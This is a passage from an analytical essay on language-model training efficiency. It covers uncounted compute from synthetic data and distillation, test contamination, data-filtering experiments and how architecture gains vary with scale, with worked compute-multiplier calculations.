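Phi-2 is the larger of the two Microsoft models that are outliers in Ruan and colleagues' data. It was trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs and scored 57.9% on MMLU, higher than Llama 2 13B, which used seven times the compute. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because another model generated much of Phi's training text, and 6ND doesn't count the compute used for that.

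A teacher model with N_t active parameters needs only a forward pass to write a token, which takes roughly 2N_t operations, while a student with N parameters takes roughly 6N to train on it. Generating the data therefore takes more compute than training on it once the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters, so any teacher above about 4 billion passes that point.

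Suppose that a teacher with 100 billion active parameters wrote 20 billion tokens for Phi-1.5. That would have taken

2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^10 = 4 × 10^21 FLOPs

which is more than three times the 1.2 × 10^21 that 6ND gives for the training itself. Phi-1.5 would then have used a sixteenth of the compute of Llama 2 7B, which it matches on MMLU, instead of a seventieth. To close the gap completely, a teacher of about 280 billion parameters would have had to write all 150 billion tokens that Phi-1.5 processed, with no text used twice. The writing cost probably explains part of Phi's lead and not the whole.

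The rest may come from the teacher's training, which is even further removed from the compute counted here, and from the narrowness of the text. The textbook-like data made Phi efficient on the subjects it covered. Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B on ARC-C and beats it on HumanEval by 34% to 13%, but trails it by 14 points on HellaSwag. On XWinograd, the multilingual test, Phi-1.5 scores 51%, no better than the weakest models in the data, while Llama 2 7B scores 75%.

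Alibaba now uses the same method at a much larger scale. Its Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions, instructions and code for Qwen3, and cleaned up trillions more that another model had extracted from PDF files. Generating 1 trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is 2% of the compute of Qwen3 32B but more than the 6ND compute of Qwen3 0.6B. Adding the full amount to each model's compute would narrow the family's range of compute and steepen its fitted slope by about a fifth. Uncounted compute can therefore bias the slope as well as the intercept.

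### Small models made from large ones

Mistral's January 2026 recipe, like Nvidia's for Minitron 4B, leaves some compute uncounted. Mistral starts from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, prunes it to 14 billion, and trains the smaller network to reproduce the larger one's predicted probabilities for each next token. It then prunes the result to 8 billion parameters and then to 3 billion, repeating the training each time. Mistral says these models needed between 1 and 3 trillion tokens.

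Training Mistral's 14B model on 3 trillion tokens took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, a twelfth of the compute used for Qwen3 14B. In Mistral's tests, it scores 82.0% on MMLU-Redux and 67.6% on MATH, compared with 83.7% and 62.0% for Qwen3 14B. A fit would estimate that Mistral's recipe is about twelve times as efficient as Alibaba's.

This estimate leaves out the compute for running and training the teacher. The teacher has to process every training token too, which adds about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOPs and cuts the advantage to less than eightfold. Training the teacher took more compute than that, but Mistral has not said how many tokens it used. If it used 10 trillion, the total rises to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOPs and the advantage shrinks to 1.6-fold. Splitting the teacher's training compute among the three sizes would restore some of the advantage.

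The method changes the model's abilities as well as moving compute around. The 14B model beats its 24B parent on MATH, 67.6% to 55.8%, but trails it on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, 74.9% to 79.3%. The extra training evidently improved its mathematical skill, while pruning removed some of its factual knowledge.

Distillation also saves compute after pretraining. Alibaba post-trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones and reports that this took a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage procedure and gave better results. This figure, too, counts only the GPU hours spent on the smaller models.

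### Leaked questions

The more leaked answers a model memorises, the more contamination can distort its multiplier. If Llama 3 8B had memorised the answers to 5% of MMLU, its score would have risen by 1.7 points, because it already answered two thirds of those questions correctly. At a slope of 0.78, that gain would be equivalent to 1.3 times the compute. Memorising 20% of the test would be equivalent to 3 times the compute.

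SuperGPQA, a 2025 test of graduate-level knowledge, provides a partial check on whether leaked MMLU questions explain Qwen's lead. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B took almost the same compute to train, and Qwen2.5's lead on MMLU amounts to a compute multiplier of 3.3. Both models predate SuperGPQA, so neither can have trained on the test itself, though old copies of some questions may have been online. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen2.5 7B scores 26.3% on SuperGPQA and Llama 3 8B scores 20.5%, a gap equivalent to about five times the compute on Qwen2.5's own slope. If leaked questions explained most of the MMLU lead, the lead should have shrunk on the newer test. This is only one pair of models, but the result is evidence against leakage as the main reason for Qwen's advantage in general knowledge.

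The evidence is weaker for mathematics, where the gaps are largest. MATH came out in 2021, long before any of these models, and Qwen2.5 7B's 30-point lead over Llama 3 8B could reflect leaked problems, extensive legitimate training on similar ones, or both. Developers take some precautions against leaks. For Qwen3's reasoning data, Alibaba discarded answers that looked too similar to possible test items, but that filter covers only the fine-tuning examples, a tiny share of the text the models were trained on.

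### Progress, uncounted compute or inflated scores

A part of the remainder counts as algorithmic progress only if it persists when all the compute is counted and the model is tested on material it has not seen. Better data filtering and mixing meet both conditions, since the labelling and small experiments behind them take little compute. So do mixture-of-experts designs, provided that N counts active parameters. Most of the post-training in these data also meets them, because a little further training brings out skills that pretraining alone would need far more compute to reach.

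Using fewer parameters and more training tokens at equal compute is progress when the score rises. With this change, Qwen3's score rose on MMLU-Pro but fell on MMLU.

When a company builds its own teacher model for synthetic data or distillation, the teacher's FLOPs are training compute that the fit misses. A company that downloads an open teacher does spend less, but only because someone else has already spent the compute. A rate meant to show how quickly latecomers can catch up should exclude the teacher's compute, while one meant to show how little compute the field as a whole needs should include it. Mertens and colleagues don't count it when estimating developer effects, and they list teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce".

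## Experiments that change one part of training at a time

A fit to released models can measure the gap between two families, but it can't identify the cause, because the families differ in data, architecture, optimiser and post-training at once. Researchers can isolate a cause by training models themselves, holding compute constant and changing one ingredient. They express the gain as a compute multiplier, which papers usually call a compute-equivalent gain.

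### Better data at equal compute

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept the architecture and training settings the same and varied only the training text, most of which came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages. The smallest models have 412 million parameters and take 2.0 × 10^19 FLOPs to train. The largest standard runs train 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens using 1.1 × 10^22 FLOPs, about a seventh of the compute of Llama 2 7B. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

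The filter mattered most. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, to recognise good documents, and kept the top-scoring 10%. A 7B model scored 41.0 on CORE when the classifier's examples of good text were instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. The model, compute and type of classifier were the same in both runs.

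The next table gives the effect of such choices in terms of compute. DCLM-Baseline is the dataset that Li and colleagues built, and FineWeb-Edu is another filtered public web dataset. All the models have about 7 billion parameters.

| Training data | Tokens (billions) | CORE | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 | 44.1 | 38.3 |
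| DCLM-Baseline | 280 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Meta's undisclosed data (Llama 2 7B) | 2,000 | 49.2 | 45.8 |

DCLM-Baseline beats FineWeb-Edu on both tests with half the compute, so its multiplier is more than 2. This is about the size of the fitted gap between the Qwen and Llama 2 families, and here only the web text differs. The last two rows imply a multiplier of about 7 on CORE and more on MMLU. Meta's training settings also differed in that comparison, but Li and colleagues used a standard architecture much like Llama's, so data probably explains most of the multiplier.

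Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain. Li and colleagues removed the passages that overlapped with MMLU and retrained the model, and its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes DataComp-LM's classifier as its baseline. The company tests each proposed change on a "ladder" of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It first fits a curve to the loss of the baseline models:

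L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. If a changed recipe reaches loss L with compute C, then

multiplier = (1/C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

The compute multiplier is the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute actually used. The company treats differences below 5% as noise. Replacing DataComp-LM's fastText classifier with the company's own, while keeping the same corpus and sampling schedule, gave an average multiplier of 1.35 on general web text. Showing the model the better documents more often added about 10%.

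The best amount of text to keep grew with scale. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size. The smallest models did best on the top three tiers and the largest on the top six. The company kept nine for the final run, but that choice was partly a guess because the run was much longer than any of the tests.

A strict filter therefore helps small models more than large ones. If a developer uses the same strict filter for a whole family, the gain shrinks as the models grow, so the filter raises the family's line but also flattens it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a stronger claim from another paper, that with enough compute, not filtering works best. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of ten datasets at 2.8 billion parameters closely matched their ranking at 7 billion (a correlation of 0.98), but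 the ranking can stay the same while the size of the gains changes.

### Small gains from architecture and optimiser

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on the Transformer, the attention-based architecture that Llama, Qwen and Mistral use. Starting from a model with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

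| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before instead of after each block | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, both before the block | 1.09 |
| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |

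These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. (Using single training curves instead of curves fitted across sizes gives 2.7.) Removing one part from a recipe built around it exaggerates what that part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T.

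Current families already share most of the components in the table, so even the 1.33-fold gain can't explain much of the gap between Llama and Qwen. A new optimiser could open a somewhat larger gap. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which Muon was about 40% more compute-efficient than AdamW across scales.

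Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, compared the effects of data and model design. They took one published model recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained every combination at the same compute budgets, up to 10^19 FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 corpus improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo 2's improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

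They conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their results suggest more overlap, since independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold over the six years, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The split also applies only to small models. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of architectural work was to make very large training runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOPs can't measure.

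### Advances that need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent from compute-dependent advances, which bears directly on family slopes. A compute-independent advance gives similar gains at low and high compute. A compute-dependent advance helps little, or even hurts, at low compute but gives larger gains at high compute. The paper classes the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent and, from published results, estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the first and 7 to 11 times for the second. It classes rotary encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7 times each. The larger estimates are rough. The 11, for example, comes from comparing the GPU hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

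They also trained small GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. Multi-query attention and sparse attention are variants that use fewer computing resources than standard attention, while FlashAttention computes standard attention faster.

| Change | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
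| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The attention variants help more in larger models, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes nearly halves when the model roughly doubles in size, so they aren't compute-independent by the paper's own definition.

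The two attention figures for the larger model also look wrong. Both variants reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, so the paper's formula should give each a multiplier of at least 1. Correcting the figures would not change the direction of the trend, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### A worked example with two slopes

Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, covers many sizes and fits the family model exactly. They fitted each architecture with

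loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives a score that rises in a straight line with log compute, as in the family equation:

score = −log10(loss − 1.9) = α × log10(C) − log10(A)

With x = log10(C), their fitted values give

Transformer: score = 0.093x − 1.936

LSTM: score = 0.067x − 1.599

The Transformer has the steeper slope and the lower intercept, and the lines cross at about 10^13 FLOPs, so the LSTM is the more efficient design only below that point. To find the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C, set the two scores equal:

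log10(multiplier) = (0.093x − 1.936 + 1.599) / 0.067 − x ≈ 0.388x − 5.03

| Loss | Transformer compute (FLOPs) | LSTM compute (FLOPs) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 6.8 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 |

Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29 at these two losses. The difference comes from rounding in the published exponents. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the multiplier 2.4 times larger.

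Fitting both architectures with a shared slope over this range would give a single multiplier of about 13, too high at one end and too low at the other by a factor of nearly two. The error grows quickly outside the range. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the researchers' extrapolation puts even the Retro Transformer about 1,300 times ahead of the LSTM, which is 100 times the shared-slope multiplier.

The same error can affect families with one released model, as the shared-slope fits showed. If the recipe's advantage grows with scale, the fit overestimates the capability of smaller models from that family and underestimates that of larger ones.

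Differences between modern families are much smaller than this. The Retro and modern Transformers have exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as nearly identical. But tests at 10^17 FLOPs can't rule out that the modern version's advantage doubles by 10^24 FLOPs. If the small difference in exponents is real, the advantage grows by a factor of 10^(7 × (0.093/0.089 − 1)), or about 2.1, over those seven orders of magnitude.

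Chen and colleagues found that adding layers to a Transformer partway through training saved proportionally more compute at larger scales. They tuned this design and the standard Transformer separately at each scale. To reach the same loss, the standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 times as much at 10^25.

Their largest model also matched GPT-3 13B on CORE with about a twentieth of the compute. Judging by loss, the added layers account for a factor of 1.8 of this reduction. The remaining factor of about 11 must come from better data and the other changes since 2020. A fit to released models could not have separated these two factors.

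Chen and colleagues note that improvements with a constant multiplier are more common than those whose multiplier changes with scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) describes an architecture whose advantage over a standard mixture-of-experts model stayed between 1.13 and 1.29 over four scales, with no trend. Equal slopes and one multiplier correctly describe such a change.

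Estimates of the compute gain from mixture-of-experts models differ. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain over dense models. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, but one reports a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOPs and the other a twentyfold gain at only 10^20. The size of the gain matters for families such as Qwen3, which include both kinds of model, because a single line fitted through them would mix the effects of architecture and scale.

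### How much past progress the experiments explain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could reproduce very little of this gain at small scale. All the changes they measured, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, together improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models raised the total to about 76-fold.

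Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute closes most of the gap. Their total of 3,360-fold multiplies three gains: 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7 from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens, and 2.6 from all the changes whose gain they assume is constant. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, about a fifth of the overall gain on a log scale. Their total excludes their estimates for better data (up to 3-fold) and tokenisers (1.7-fold), which would together account for most of the remainder.

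This accounting depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When the researchers changed it by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The unexplained factor could be as large as 45, or there could be no unexplained factor. They measured the exponents on models with at most 29 million parameters and acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as thoroughly as Transformers.

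When efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of reference also matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to dense Transformers, because they assume a constant twofold gap between mixture-of-experts and dense Transformers. Llama-2-equivalent compute has the same weakness. If a newer family has a steeper slope than Llama 2, its multiplier rises with every larger model its developer trains, even if the recipe stays the same.

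### Loss, benchmarks and combinations

Most of these experiments measure loss, whereas the family fits use benchmark scores, and the two can rank recipes differently. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the final loss of every pretraining run was within 1% of the lowest, yet the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best benchmark score. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 1.2 times the compute, which is as large as the individual gains from several of the architectural changes. Benchmarks have other problems. Patel and Han got noisy scores, and they expect that coding or problem-solving tests would favour quite different data. DCLM-Baseline produced models that were strong on general knowledge but weaker at code and mathematics.

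Researchers have also tested few combinations of design choices. Li and colleagues were able to vary only one at a time. In their experiments, adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources raised the CORE score of a model trained on C4, an older web dataset, by 2.2 points but lowered the score of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2 points. The value of a data source therefore depends on the rest of the mixture, so results from one company's recipe may not apply to another's.

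Reflection AI's procedure addresses part of this problem. The company regularly bundles its accepted changes, trains the next-larger model on the ladder, and keeps the bundle if the result matches the forecast. The final model used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs by the 6ND estimate, and its loss matched the forecast. This is good evidence that a careful ladder can forecast pretraining loss at the scale of today's larger open models.

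Post-training is harder to test this way. Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Patel and Han include it, and Forethought knows of no published curve relating the gains from reinforcement learning to compute. Post-training may explain much of the fitted gaps on MATH, which are far larger than those on general knowledge.
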